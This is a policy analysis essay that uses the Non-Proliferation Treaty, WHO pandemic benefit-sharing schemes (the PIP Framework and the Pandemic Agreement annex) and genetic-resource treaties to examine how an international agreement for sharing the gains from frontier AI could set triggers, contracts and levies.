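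India gained access to civil nuclear trade without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American law and the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had barred such trade with India, as Levine (2015) explains in *When Strategic Optimism and Nonproliferation Collide*. The United States and India announced plans for a nuclear deal in July 2005, and the group exempted India from its rules in September 2008. India agreed to open its civil reactors to inspection and continue its pause in nuclear testing, but it kept its weapons and the reactors that supplied them. In return, the United States gained a closer partner in Asia. Other states could see that a country important enough to the United States might stay outside the treaty for decades and still receive the benefits its members had given up nuclear weapons to get, and Pakistan soon asked for a similar deal.

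Iran ratified the treaty in 1970 and has long claimed that Article IV gives it the right to enrich uranium. The treaty doesn't prohibit enrichment for peaceful purposes, so a member can legally come close to being able to build a weapon. But Iran hid nuclear work from the IAEA, whose board found in 2005 that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. In a separate 2015 deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67% and its stockpile to 300 kg in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, although inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. From 2021, Iran enriched uranium to 60%, much closer to the roughly 90% used in weapons.

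By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of this enriched uranium, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, and UN sanctions returned that September. A follower in an AI agreement could conclude from the American withdrawal in 2018 that keeping its promises might not stop the leader from ending the deal after an election.

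### What an AI agreement could copy

Inspectors can check nuclear promises partly because bombs need rare materials. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. It can weigh stocks, seal containers and compare the totals with a country's records. Model weights are harder to track because, unlike plutonium, they can be copied in minutes. Chips are easier to count, so some proposals for an AI version of the treaty start with them. But training methods keep improving, so a number of chips that was safe one year might train a dangerous model a few years later, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb changes much more slowly.

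Civil and military uses are also easier to separate in nuclear technology than in AI, though only partly. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, far below weapons grade, and a country can buy this fuel abroad without owning an enrichment plant. A country that does own one could enrich reactor-grade uranium further for a bomb, with around three-quarters of the enrichment work already done. The uses of the best AI models are harder to separate because the same model can help design drugs, write software and plan military operations. A narrow model that only detects disease outbreaks is more like a reactor that runs on imported fuel.

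Hosted access also resembles a fuel supply, because the recipient gets the benefit while the supplier keeps the means of producing it. But stopping fuel deliveries leaves more time to settle a dispute, since a reactor can run for a year or more on the fuel it already has, while a developer can end hosted access immediately. A required notice period would give the parties to an AI agreement some of that time.

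The treaty also preserved an existing lead. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and the other parties knew what kind of weapon they were giving up. Parties to an AI agreement would be bargaining over systems that nobody has built. Stafford and Trager treat the nuclear case as a simpler version of their model, in which the leader has already made the decisive breakthrough. They argue that the treaty still shows why the gap between leaders and followers matters, since the superpowers offered technology because several states were close to building a bomb. But this leaves out the leader's fear of being overtaken, which sustains sharing in their model. The superpowers already had the bomb, and they feared having more nuclear rivals.

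The treaty also did not stop the leading nuclear powers from racing each other. Despite Article VI, the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles for most of the Cold War. The numbers started to fall only in the late 1980s, around the time they were negotiating a separate treaty, START I, which limited each side to about 6,000 deployed warheads.

An AI agreement on the same pattern would have the United States and China jointly offer other countries access to AI in return for not starting frontier programmes. That could keep a third country out of the race, which would help because, in Gan's model, labs are less willing to slow down when they have more rivals. But it would not slow the American and Chinese programmes. For that, the two governments would need to agree to limits on each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with warheads,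 and access to civil technology would be at most a small part of what each received in return.

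## Fixing the terms before an emergency: pathogen samples and vaccines at the WHO

The Non-Proliferation Treaty never specified how much technology supplier countries had to share. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) have twice tried to settle in advance how much would be shared, first for influenza and then for any disease that could cause a pandemic. In both schemes, countries quickly hand over samples of dangerous pathogens, and vaccine makers promise a portion of their output. The influenza scheme dates from 2011. Governments adopted the wider one in 2025, but it can't start until they agree on an annex they are still negotiating.

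### Indonesia's refusal

Since 1952, a WHO network of laboratories has tracked influenza around the world. National laboratories send samples to a few specialised centres, which choose the strains that vaccines should target and pass them on to manufacturers. For decades, countries sent samples without asking for anything in return.

By early 2007, Indonesia had recorded more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. It then learned that CSL, an Australian company, had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. Indonesia expected wealthier countries to buy any such vaccine first. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, stopped sending H5N1 samples to the network and demanded terms that would guarantee Indonesia a supply. She also signed a preliminary agreement with Baxter, an American manufacturer, on making vaccines.

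The refusal gave Indonesia leverage. Influenza viruses keep changing, so manufacturers needed recent samples, and Indonesia had many of the recent human cases. But withholding samples was dangerous for Indonesians too, since the network might have missed a mutation that let the virus spread easily between people.

In May 2007, WHO members agreed to negotiate new rules. They adopted the resulting Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011.

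### How the influenza framework works

The framework covers influenza viruses that could cause a human pandemic, but not seasonal strains. It isn't a treaty, so it relies on two standard contracts to create legal duties. The first applies when one laboratory in the network sends a sample to another, and under it neither should seek patents on the sample itself. The second is between WHO and anyone outside the network who wants samples, such as a vaccine company.

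A company that makes vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. The first two are to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it produces it, or to reserve at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. WHO may agree to a share anywhere from 5% to 20%. Two similar options cover antiviral drugs. The last two are to license manufacturers in developing countries to make the products, either on fair terms or without royalties.

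Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year, an amount the framework set at half of the network's running costs. WHO spends most of it on laboratories and disease monitoring in poorer countries and keeps the rest for use in a pandemic.

According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, companies have paid $350 million so far, which has supported 86 countries. Full payment from 2012 to 2025 would have been $392 million, so they have paid about nine-tenths of it. WHO has also signed more than 100 of the second type of contract, which together secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs.

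The vaccine promise is for a share of output, so the number of doses WHO receives depends on how many the factories make. If they made 4 billion doses in a year, WHO would receive about 440 million, enough to give 220 million people two doses each.

Nobody knows whether companies and governments would honour these contracts in an emergency, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, and the framework did not apply to COVID-19, which is caused by a coronavirus. The annual payments are some evidence that companies will keep their promises, but paying $28 million a year between them is much easier than sending vaccine abroad while people at home are waiting for it.

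### Two vaccine queues

The 2009 influenza pandemic began while governments were still negotiating the framework. Wealthy countries ordered nearly all the vaccine that manufacturers could make. Australia told CSL to meet Australian needs before exporting doses to the United States. In September, the United States promised to donate 10% of its supply, but when production ran late, it decided to vaccinate Americans at high risk first. WHO delivered about 78 million doses to 77 countries in 2010, after the main wave had passed in much of the world.

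A similar queue formed for COVID-19 vaccines. WHO and its partners set up COVAX, a programme to buy vaccines jointly and distribute them fairly among countries. Wealthy governments supported it but also reserved doses in separate deals with manufacturers. In mid-January 2021, WHO's director-general said that at least 49 higher-income countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered just 25 doses.

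COVAX also depended heavily on a single manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India that spring, the Indian government held back exports for months. COVAX had hoped to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but it did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Gavi (2024), the vaccine alliance that helped run COVAX, reports that COVAX eventually helped provide 2 billion doses to 146 countries. That was a large achievement, but many of the doses arrived late.

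Money was therefore only part of the problem. India was much poorer than the countries that bought early, but it could keep doses because the factory was on its territory. African countries had neither the money to buy early nor much vaccine production of their own, so they ended up at the back of the queue. Africa had 20% of the world's people but only 0.1% of its vaccine production, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gavi proposes US$ 189 million in new incentives to boost vaccine manufacturing*.

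Governments also raced to buy COVID-19 vaccines, and COVAX's promise to share doses did little to slow them. A government that fully trusted COVAX would have had less reason to buy early, but few trusted it that much. Each separate purchase left COVAX with less to offer, which made distrust more reasonable. A promise to share the gains from AI could fail in the same way if the leader in the AI race made it before setting aside anything to share.

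### What the Pandemic Agreement promises

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. A fixed share of production was one of developing countries' key requests, according to Geneva Graduate Institute's *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025), and they obtained it in Article 12 (full text in "The World and Japan" Database, 2025).

Under Article 12, each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its vaccines, drugs and tests for the disease as they were produced. It would donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the 20% for WHO at affordable prices.

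Suppose a company makes 50 million doses of a vaccine each month:

| | One month | Four months |
|---|---|---|
| Total production | 50 million | 200 million |
| Minimum donation to WHO | 5 million | 20 million |
| Further doses for WHO at affordable prices, if the company meets the target | 5 million | 20 million |
| Doses left for other buyers | 40 million | 160 million |

The timing of delivery matters as much as the percentage. If other buyers had ordered the first 200 million doses and the company filled orders in the sequence it received them, WHO would wait four months for its first dose. Under Article 12, it would have up to 40 million doses by then.

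Only the donation is a firm minimum. The article allows flexibility on the other 10%, depending on the company's "nature and capacity", so WHO could count on only 20 million of the 40 million doses over the four months. The total also depends on how many companies take part. If participants made 60% of the world's supply, the 20% target would be 12% of world production, and the minimum donation would be 6%.

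Article 12 is much less specific about smaller crises. If WHO declares a "public health emergency of international concern" but not a pandemic emergency, the annex only has to include "options" for access to products. Covington's *The World Health Organization's Emerging Pathogen Access System* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, points out that negotiators have not yet defined an affordable price or decided when a company must sign its contract, for example when it files for a patent or when it seeks approval to sell a product.

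The agreement requires less of governments, although they did much of the hoarding. In a pandemic emergency, each "should avoid" national stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its expected needs. Each must also "consider" reserving part of its purchases for countries in difficulty. A committee will help countries carry out the agreement, but it can only make non-binding recommendations and must be "non-punitive". Disputes can go to arbitration only if both sides consent.

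### Why the annex is unfinished

Governments left the details of Article 12 to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. They can't sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts this annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them ratify it. Negotiators missed their first deadline, in May 2026. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, reports that the Assembly gave them another year on 22 May. They could ask for a special session at the end of 2026 if they finished sooner, but few people involved in the talks expected that.

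In July, the African Group and the European Union each proposed a design. Both designs include a network of laboratories under WHO coordination, permanent identifiers for tracing samples and genetic sequences, and binding contracts. They differ mainly in who holds the data and when users start to owe something for it.

In the African Group's federated model, each country or region keeps its own samples and data. Users register once with a central catalogue, which directs their requests to whoever holds the material. Analysis runs where the data are, and users receive only the results. *Pandemic Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) quotes the proposal's principle as "Access is granted, the resource is not." To get access, a manufacturer must accept the holder's terms and sign a contract with WHO to donate 10% of any resulting products and supply another 10% at cost.

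This is the same idea as hosted access to an AI model, except that here the poorer countries keep control. The European Union and others object that such a system could delay research. In reply, the African Group points to a European genomic data project that works similarly across 22 countries and, according to the proposal, can answer queries in about 5 to 30 minutes.

Scientists already share sequences in many ways, including through databases that anyone can use without registering. The EU's hybrid model would connect these routes under common rules, with obligations that vary by user and level of emergency. Countries could also share samples outside the WHO system on terms they negotiated themselves. Supporters hope this flexibility would attract more participants. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries, objects that the model would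 let some users take pathogens or data without owing anything in return.

The two sides also disagree about contracts. In December 2025, more than 80 countries submitted draft standard contracts that would require benefit-sharing from the moment a user gets access. Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries prefer to vary the duties by type of user and stage of research. They fear that one rigid contract would burden small companies and lead researchers to avoid the system. The annex could instead set only minimum requirements and leave WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer.

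The EU's chief negotiator has criticised the demand for contracts as a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries in September, replied that it saw "nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). After 2009 and COVID-19, these countries have good reason to distrust promises that leave the details for later. The influenza framework could be a model for a compromise, since its contracts have a standard form but let companies choose among several commitments.

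Another dispute concerns which pathogens countries have to share. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, a report on the September talks for Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) cites one delegate as saying that some developed countries wanted access to pathogens that could cause an international emergency short of a pandemic, but would not promise products in such an emergency. Another delegate said that developing countries would not accept a duty to share pathogens if benefits started only later. Under those terms, a country could supply the sample that led to a vaccine but not be entitled to any doses because its own outbreak was too small.

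The next session ran from 2 to 13 November. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African Group and three other countries, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience". The session ended without a finished annex. Governments repeated their aim to complete it for the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

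These talks are harder than the influenza talks partly because the annex has to cover diseases that nobody has identified yet, as well as genetic sequences, which anyone can copy and send within seconds. Indonesia could withhold a physical sample that manufacturers needed, but today's providers have less to withhold once a sequence is public, so they want a signed contract before they release the sequence.

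### Samples or market approval

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that works on access to medicines, thinks negotiators are relying on the wrong source of leverage. KEI's director, James Love, argues in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (2026) that governments should require any company that wants to sell a pandemic product in their country to show that it has a contract with WHO, whether or not it has used samples or data from the WHO system. The proposal would fit into two paragraphs of the annex.

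Love gives three reasons for separating the duty to share vaccines from access to samples. First, companies can often get a pathogen elsewhere, as they could once COVID-19 had spread around the world, and many countries have already agreed to share pathogens outside the WHO system. Second, conditions on access make it harder for researchers to combine data from many sources. Third, when a company designs a drug with an AI model trained on millions of sequences, it may be impossible to prove that a particular sequence contributed to the drug.

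The source of leverage matters. Suppose a company expects to earn 100 from a pandemic vaccine, and a contract with WHO would cost it 20. If WHO refuses to give it a sample, the company can get the virus elsewhere after a short delay that costs it 5, so it doesn't sign. But if countries that account for 60 of its expected earnings would refuse to approve its vaccine, it would rather sign.

The threat is weak because governments might not carry it out. A health minister would have to keep a working vaccine from voters during a pandemic because its manufacturer had not signed a contract that mainly benefits other countries. If the company thinks the chance that governments will do this is below one in three, its expected loss from refusing is less than 20, and it still won't sign. Love concedes that countries and manufacturers could ignore the rule, as they could under any system. He also says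 the opposition comes from countries that don't want to enforce the shares or doubt that others would.

A government could make its threat to refuse approval more believable by requiring a contract before an emergency, for example as a condition for selling seasonal influenza vaccine. Refusing approval would then harm the public much less. But Love's text rules this out, because it applies only to products for the pathogen in question.

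Pakistan, however, is one of the countries that want to tie contracts to access. It told the November session that being able to find a pathogen somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly and confidently when they can see what they get in return. Poorer countries also control their own samples. Under KEI's plan, they would depend on regulators in the largest markets, many of them regulators from the countries that bought up vaccines in 2009 and 2021.

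Access contracts are more useful early on, when only one or two countries have the pathogen, and market approval is more useful once the disease has spread. Indonesia's samples were valuable because few others had them, but a sample of COVID-19 soon gave its holder no leverage. Love's proposal would allow both sources of leverage.

In AI, market approval could give countries outside the race leverage over developers. India, for example, has nothing like a pathogen sample to withhold from American developers, but it has a very large number of potential customers. A group of such countries could allow only companies that have signed a benefit-sharing contract to sell frontier AI services. This wouldn't work well for open-weight models, which people can download without a seller. It also wouldn't give China much leverage over leading American developers that don't offer their main services there.

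### Terms for an AI agreement

An AI agreement, like the Windfall Clause, would be easiest to sign before anyone knows who will win. Such an agreement may still work among the leading American developers, since none is certain to stay ahead. It is less promising between the United States and China, because both already know which country leads.

Each party may also wait for the others to commit first. South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of developing countries, proposes that countries' duties begin only after a minimum share of manufacturers has joined. In AI, a follower's restraint could begin only once developers holding, say, 80% of the leader's frontier compute have signed their contracts. The follower would then not have to stop first and hope for the benefits later.

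The agreement also needs a clear trigger and someone other than the leader to decide when it has been met. Whoever decides will face pressure. In 2009, WHO's declaration of a pandemic activated vaccine contracts that several European governments had signed in advance, and critics later accused WHO of exaggerating the danger to the benefit of manufacturers.

For AI, the trigger could be a level of profit, but a company can use accounting to delay reaching it. It could be a score on a capability test, but a developer could avoid the test by keeping its best model private. A fixed date is the hardest to manipulate, although it might come before there is much to share or after the race is over.

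Copying the influenza framework's two kinds of benefit could reduce this dependence on a single event. Developers could make a modest annual payment from the day they signed and owe a larger share once the trigger was met. South Centre's *The WHO CAPlus Discussions on Pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* (2023) similarly argues that users of pathogens should pay money as well as supply products. Annual payments would give recipients something even if the trigger was never met, and a missed payment would be an early sign that a company might not honour the larger promise.

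The larger share could be a percentage of current capacity, as in Article 12. If a developer used 500,000 chips to serve its newest model, a 10% donation would be the output of 50,000 of them, and the amount would grow with the fleet. Recipients would get access at the same time as paying customers instead of waiting until demand had fallen. The developer might respond by serving a weaker model to the public and keeping its best one for internal research, so the contract should count internal use too.

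Contracts with companies are not enough, because a government can stop a company from fulfilling them, as India did with the Serum Institute. An American developer's promise to serve foreign users would be worth little if the US government could block that service with export controls. The United States would therefore have to promise not to interfere, except on narrow grounds that the agreement set out in advance. The Pandemic Agreement is weak on this point, because its parties only "recognize the importance" of keeping emergency trade measures targeted and temporary.

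Even a clear promise becomes hard to keep in a crisis. A country of 60 million people that makes 30 million doses of a two-dose vaccine each month could vaccinate everyone in four months if it kept all the doses, but would need five if it gave away 20%. Its government would have to explain to the last people in the queue why they had to wait another month. A country leading in AI would face similar pressure if it needed all its compute to respond to a cyberattack, or if its military thought a rival was about to overtake it.

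Smaller shares and wider production would ease that pressure. If factories or data centres were spread across several countries, no single government could cut off the whole supply. Monthly deliveries would also help, since recipients would notice a breach quickly and could respond before they had lost much.

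## Tracing use and collecting payment: genetic resource treaties

A small number of companies make most of the world's vaccines, so WHO knows whom to approach for a share. Users of other genetic resources, such as crop seeds, soil bacteria and medicinal plants, are harder to find. Any seed company, drug maker or university can use these materials, and a product may not appear for ten or twenty years. Governments have tried charging users only when someone can trace a product to a particular source. They have also tried a general levy, which every company in an industry pays whether or not anyone can show what it used.

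### Negotiating case by case

The Convention on Biological Diversity, which opened for signature in 1992, recognised that each state controls access to the genetic resources in its territory. Anyone who wants to study a plant or microbe needs that state's consent and must agree terms with the provider, including how to share any benefits. Almost every country has joined, and the United States is the main exception.

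At first, hardly anyone checked what happened after a sample left the country. A company could collect a plant in Peru and patent a drug from it in Germany, where the authorities had no duty to ask about the plant. The convention's Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, tries to close this gap in three steps:

1. The user applies to the provider country for a permit and negotiates a contract.
2. The provider country registers the permit in an international database, where it serves as proof that the user obtained the material lawfully.
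3. The user's own government must make sure that users on its territory have followed the provider's rules. It names at least one checkpoint, such as a patent office or research funder, to collect information about where material came from.

Even a good contract pays little if no product reaches the market. In the 1990s, South Africa's state research council patented an appetite suppressant from Hoodia, a succulent that the San people had long chewed on hunting trips. After a public outcry, the council promised the San 6% of its royalties and 8% of the payments it received as development progressed. Pfizer and then Unilever each tried to develop a product but gave up, so the San received very little.

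Negotiating can also cost more than the provider can expect to earn. Suppose each side spends $30,000 worth of time on a contract. The sample has a one in 5,000 chance of leading to a drug with $1 billion in sales, of which the provider would get 1%, or $10 million. The expected royalty is $2,000, compared with the $60,000 spent on negotiation. If the provider holds out for a higher percentage, the negotiation takes longer and the result doesn't change much.

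Scientists complain that the rules obstruct research with no commercial purpose. *When the Cure Kills* (2018), by Prathapan and colleagues, argued that national laws under the convention had made it hard to collect and exchange specimens, even for taxonomists, who describe species and rarely earn anything from them. More than 170 other scientists signed the article. *The Nagoya Protocol Could Backfire on the Global South*, by Deplazes-Zemp and colleagues, warned the same year that the burden could drive researchers away from the countries the protocol was meant to help. These critics must comply with the rules themselves, and nobody has a reliable count of abandoned projects. But their complaints are consistent with the arithmetic above, since a taxonomist faces much of the same paperwork with little chance of a royalty.

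Compliance is even harder to measure. Checkpoints mostly identify users who declare themselves, so a company that says nothing about a plant's origin may go unnoticed. Many members have also been slow to write the national rules the protocol calls for. In *Rethink the Expansion of Access and Benefit Sharing* (2020), Laird, Wynberg and colleagues concluded that the approach had delivered much less than its founders hoped, and they warned against simply extending it to genetic data.

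### One contract for every seed

Case-by-case bargaining suits crop breeding particularly badly, because a modern wheat variety can have dozens of ancestors from many countries. In 2001, governments adopted a separate agreement for crops, the International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture. Its 155 parties share seeds and other plant material through a common system that covers 35 groups of crops and 29 forage species. Breeders accept a standard contract instead of negotiating, and any payment goes to a common fund rather than to the country the material came from.

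Governments settled the contract's terms in 2006. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–29 November 2025* (2025) sets out the two ways to pay:

- The user can pay 0.77% of its gross sales of any new product that contains material from the system, but only if it restricts others from using that product for research and breeding.
- Alternatively, it can pay 0.5% of its sales of every product of that crop, whether or not the products contain shared material and whether or not others can use them.

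Suppose a company sells $100 million of wheat seed a year, including $10 million of a new variety bred from material in the common system. Under the first option, it pays $77,000 a year if it patents the variety and stops other breeders from using it, and nothing if it leaves the variety open to them. Under the second option, it pays $500,000 a year in either case. The second option saves a company money only if restricted varieties containing shared material make up more than about 65% of its sales of the crop, so few companies have a reason to choose it.

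The exemption is reasonable, since a variety that other breeders can use is itself a shared benefit, but it also gives companies an easy way to avoid payment. Many countries protect new varieties with breeders' rights, which stop competitors from selling the same seed but let them breed from it. A company that relies on those rights instead of a patent can keep much of its commercial advantage and owe nothing. It can also avoid payment by using seed from its own collection or from a supplier outside the system.

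The treaty's members hoped to raise $116 million for the fund between 2009 and 2014. The first compulsory payment by a user arrived only in 2018, when the Dutch vegetable breeder Nunhems paid $119,083. At a rate of 0.77% of sales, that corresponds to about $15 million in sales. Governments have provided most of the money since. At the treaty's meeting in Lima in November 2025, Spain, speaking for the European countries, said that compulsory payments by users made up only 2% of contributions. At that ratio, users would be paying for about $220,000 of the $11 million the fund is putting into its latest 28 projects. A draft resolution noted that the private sector had made no voluntary contributions in 2024 and 2025, but delegates deleted the sentence at the United States' request.

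The system does work for sharing seeds, though. Gene banks have sent out millions of samples under its standard contract, without negotiating each transfer separately. So a standard contract can solve the problem of access while doing almost nothing to solve the problem of payment.

### Twelve years of talks about reform

In 2013, members began trying to raise more money from users. One proposal was a subscription, under which a company would pay a percentage of all its seed sales for access to the whole system, so no one would have to trace which material went into which variety. Most developing countries wanted subscription to be the only option. Many developed countries wanted to keep a second option for companies that needed just one sample, which would still require tracing.

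The parties also disagreed about the system's scope. Developed countries favoured opening it to all crops, but most developing countries resisted because they would lose control over more of their own plants. Developing countries wanted payments to cover genetic data as well as seeds, which many developed countries opposed because the treaty does not define such data.

After a working group had met 14 times, the chair of the Lima meeting presented a compromise on the last evening, in English only. Members would adopt the new contract immediately but set its payment rates and thresholds at their next meeting. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Switzerland, the United States and several European countries supported the compromise, while India, speaking for a large group of developing countries, objected to its payment structure and to the closed-door talks that produced it. *Seed Treaty*,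 an account by Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) for Third World Network, describes the proposal as clearly favouring developed countries. The compromise failed, and the 2006 contract remains in force.

Both sides had reasons to hold out. Agreeing would have required the developing countries to accept a new contract before knowing what it would pay them. The existing rules cost companies almost nothing, so their governments could accept a failure to agree. An AI agreement that started with a weak payment rule and a promise to improve it later could stall in the same way, because users who already have access have little reason to agree to pay more for it.

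### When the sample becomes a file

Both treaties depended on the movement of physical material. A provider could refuse to send a seed or a plant until the user had signed an agreement. Genetic sequencing has weakened that control. John and Chandrashekar (2026), in *CBD COP17*, explain that scientists can read an organism's genetic code and store it digitally, as what diplomats call digital sequence information. Anyone can download it from public databases. Mongabay (2024) describes how drug, biotech and cosmetics companies use these databases for free, and how many of the companies make large profits from them.

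Suppose a company wants a better enzyme for washing powder. It downloads 10,000 sequences from organisms in 80 countries, compares them by computer and designs a new enzyme that matches none of them exactly. A laboratory then makes the enzyme from scratch. No sample has crossed a border, and no provider has had a chance to ask for a contract. Even if the company wanted to pay, it would not know how much it owed to whom, because the design might depend mainly on one sequence or a little on all 10,000. At $30,000 a contract, signing one with each country would cost $2.4 million before the company knew whether the enzyme worked.

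Members of the Convention on Biological Diversity responded in 2024 by creating the Cali Fund, which doesn't require anyone to trace a sequence. Companies in industries that depend on genetic data are invited to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue each year. These industries include pharmaceuticals, cosmetics, biotechnology, and plant and animal breeding. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the members' decision also names AI firms. At least half of the money is for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

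A company with $10 billion in revenue and $2 billion in profit would contribute $20 million at 1% of profit or $10 million at 0.1% of revenue. Revenue is the cheaper basis for any company with a profit margin above 10%. To collect $1 billion a year at 0.1% of revenue, the fund would need contributions from companies with a combined annual revenue of $1 trillion.

The Cali Fund has collected $7,085, whereas the UN had hoped for between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. The contributors are two British companies, TierraViva AI and Prozomix, and the Belgian company E-BIOM, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Two others have pledged a further $3,571. The Cali Fund's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026) records that at the end of 2025, ten months after opening, the fund had received a single contribution of $1,000, on which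 it earned $7 in interest and paid $10 in fees.

### Why companies don't pay a voluntary levy

The rates are only indicative and no company has to contribute. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP (in a report carried by The Straits Times) that a company may ask "why it should contribute when its competitors are not doing so". A payment of 1% of profits is small, but a company that pays gains nothing over rivals that don't, because the databases stay open to everyone. Governments could change this by making the payment compulsory or rewarding companies that contribute. As of October 2026, no country had passed or was considering a law to encourage contributions, according to Pakhi Das of the environmental group Plant-for-the-Planet.

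Companies also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again to a country that charges under its own law, and they want to know how recipients will spend the money. The main international pharmaceutical lobby group, IFPMA, called the rates "commercially unrealistic" in a submission that Sherrington and Healy obtained. It wanted companies to choose how much they gave, and it asked for a guarantee that contributions would remain voluntary. The worry about double payment seems reasonable, and governments could fix it by accepting the fund's receipts as proof of payment. Keeping contributions voluntary and letting companies set the amount would leave the fund roughly as it is now.

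The convention's members discussed the fund again in October 2026 at COP17, their conference in Yerevan. Near the end of the talks, the COP17 president sent a letter, the *Ministerial Consultation*, asking ministers whether companies should calculate contributions from their total revenue or be able to count only the products that use sequence data. A company that makes both painkillers and shampoo would prefer the second option. But someone would then have to decide which products use the data, which would require tracing again.

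The president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, reaffirmed the two rates and called for a study of the product-based alternative. It supported giving contributors annual certificates as an incentive to pay, but did not settle the certificates' legal effect. The draft also allowed the fund to start distributing money before its next conference if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that countries approved all the major texts and will next meet in Ecuador in 2028.

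Nobody has yet been required to pay into the Cali Fund, so its failure is evidence about voluntary payment, not mandatory levies. The plant treaty's contract is legally binding and has raised more, but still very little, because companies can arrange their business so that they owe nothing.

### Charging governments for the high seas

No country owns the sponges and microbes of the open ocean, so users have no provider to bargain with. The UN's high seas treaty, which took effect in January 2026, deals with this by separating information about use from the duty to pay. Researchers notify a central clearing house before collecting material. The samples and data receive a common identifier, and researchers put them in repositories that others can use.

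Governments make the first payments. Each year, every developed member pays into a special fund an amount equal to half its contribution to the treaty's budget. A country that owes $1 million towards the budget pays another $500,000 for benefit-sharing, even if none of its companies has sold a product from the deep sea. Members can later agree on other payments, such as a percentage of sales or a regular fee that rises with the level of use. A member can delay the new rules for itself by up to four years.

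This gives the fund some income long before there is a product to trace. But the sums will be small, because they depend on the cost of running a treaty organisation rather than on earnings from the ocean. In an AI agreement, governments could tie their contributions to the amount of frontier compute on their territory and each decide how to recover the cost from developers.

### What an AI agreement could charge for

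The use of AI models would be at least as hard to trace, and so to charge for, as the use of genetic data. One difficulty is distillation, in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. The original developer can record which customers asked which questions, but a rival can buy access through resellers or hundreds of separate accounts, or gather answers that ordinary users have posted online. If company B trains on A's answers, C trains on B's, and D mixes C's answers with its own data, D may have benefited from A's work without knowing it. No test could establish that D fairly owes A 2% of its revenue rather than 0.2%.

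Tracing also puts the most honest users at a disadvantage. A developer that keeps careful records of its training data gives the collector the evidence needed to bill it, while one that deletes its records can deny having used the data. The same problem already affects genetic data used for AI. *‘Where applicable’* (González Senosiain, 2026) describes the Yerevan dispute over who pays as including data used by artificial intelligence.

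Drafters should be especially careful about copying the plant treaty's exemption for products that remain open to others. In AI, the closest equivalent would charge developers that keep their model weights private and exempt those that publish them. This would reward developers for releasing weights, which is much riskier than letting other breeders use a seed variety.

A general levy avoids these problems, but the parties would have to agree on what to charge. Revenue and compute are the most obvious candidates, and they would place the burden on different developers. Suppose one company sells its models widely, while another keeps its best model for internal research:

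| | Company that sells widely | Company that keeps its best model internal |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | 100 | 20 |
| Annual spending on compute | 40 | 60 |
| Payment under a 5% levy on revenue | 5 | 1 |
| Payment under a 6% levy on compute | 2.4 | 3.6 |

Both levies raise 6 in total, but the one on revenue falls mainly on the company that is sharing its technology with customers, while the one on compute falls mainly on the company that may be racing hardest. A levy on revenue also risks repeating the dispute from Yerevan. A company that puts AI into a search engine or an office program could claim that hardly any of its sales come from AI, and a charge on its total revenue would include business unrelated to AI.

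Compute is easier to count, but it is a poor measure of gains. A levy on all compute would charge a hospital that runs a diagnostic model, so the agreement would need a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary users. Developers also keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, which would shrink the payment relative to what they earn.

At the Cali Fund's rates, neither kind of levy would do much to slow a race. In the earlier example of a winner that gains 100 and a loser that gains nothing, a levy of 1% of the winner's profits would narrow the gap from 100 to 98, even if all the money went to the loser. Narrowing it to 40 would take a 30% levy. A low levy can pay for hospitals, internet access and AI training in poorer countries, which may be reason enough to have one, but drafters shouldn't present it as a restraint on the leader.

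A high levy on compute might also slow a race by making each additional training run more expensive for everyone. It would act more like a common limit on the pace of development than a promise to share the benefits. However, a government determined to win could return the money to its own developers as subsidies. The agreement would have to restrict those refunds, but a military programme could hide them in its budget.

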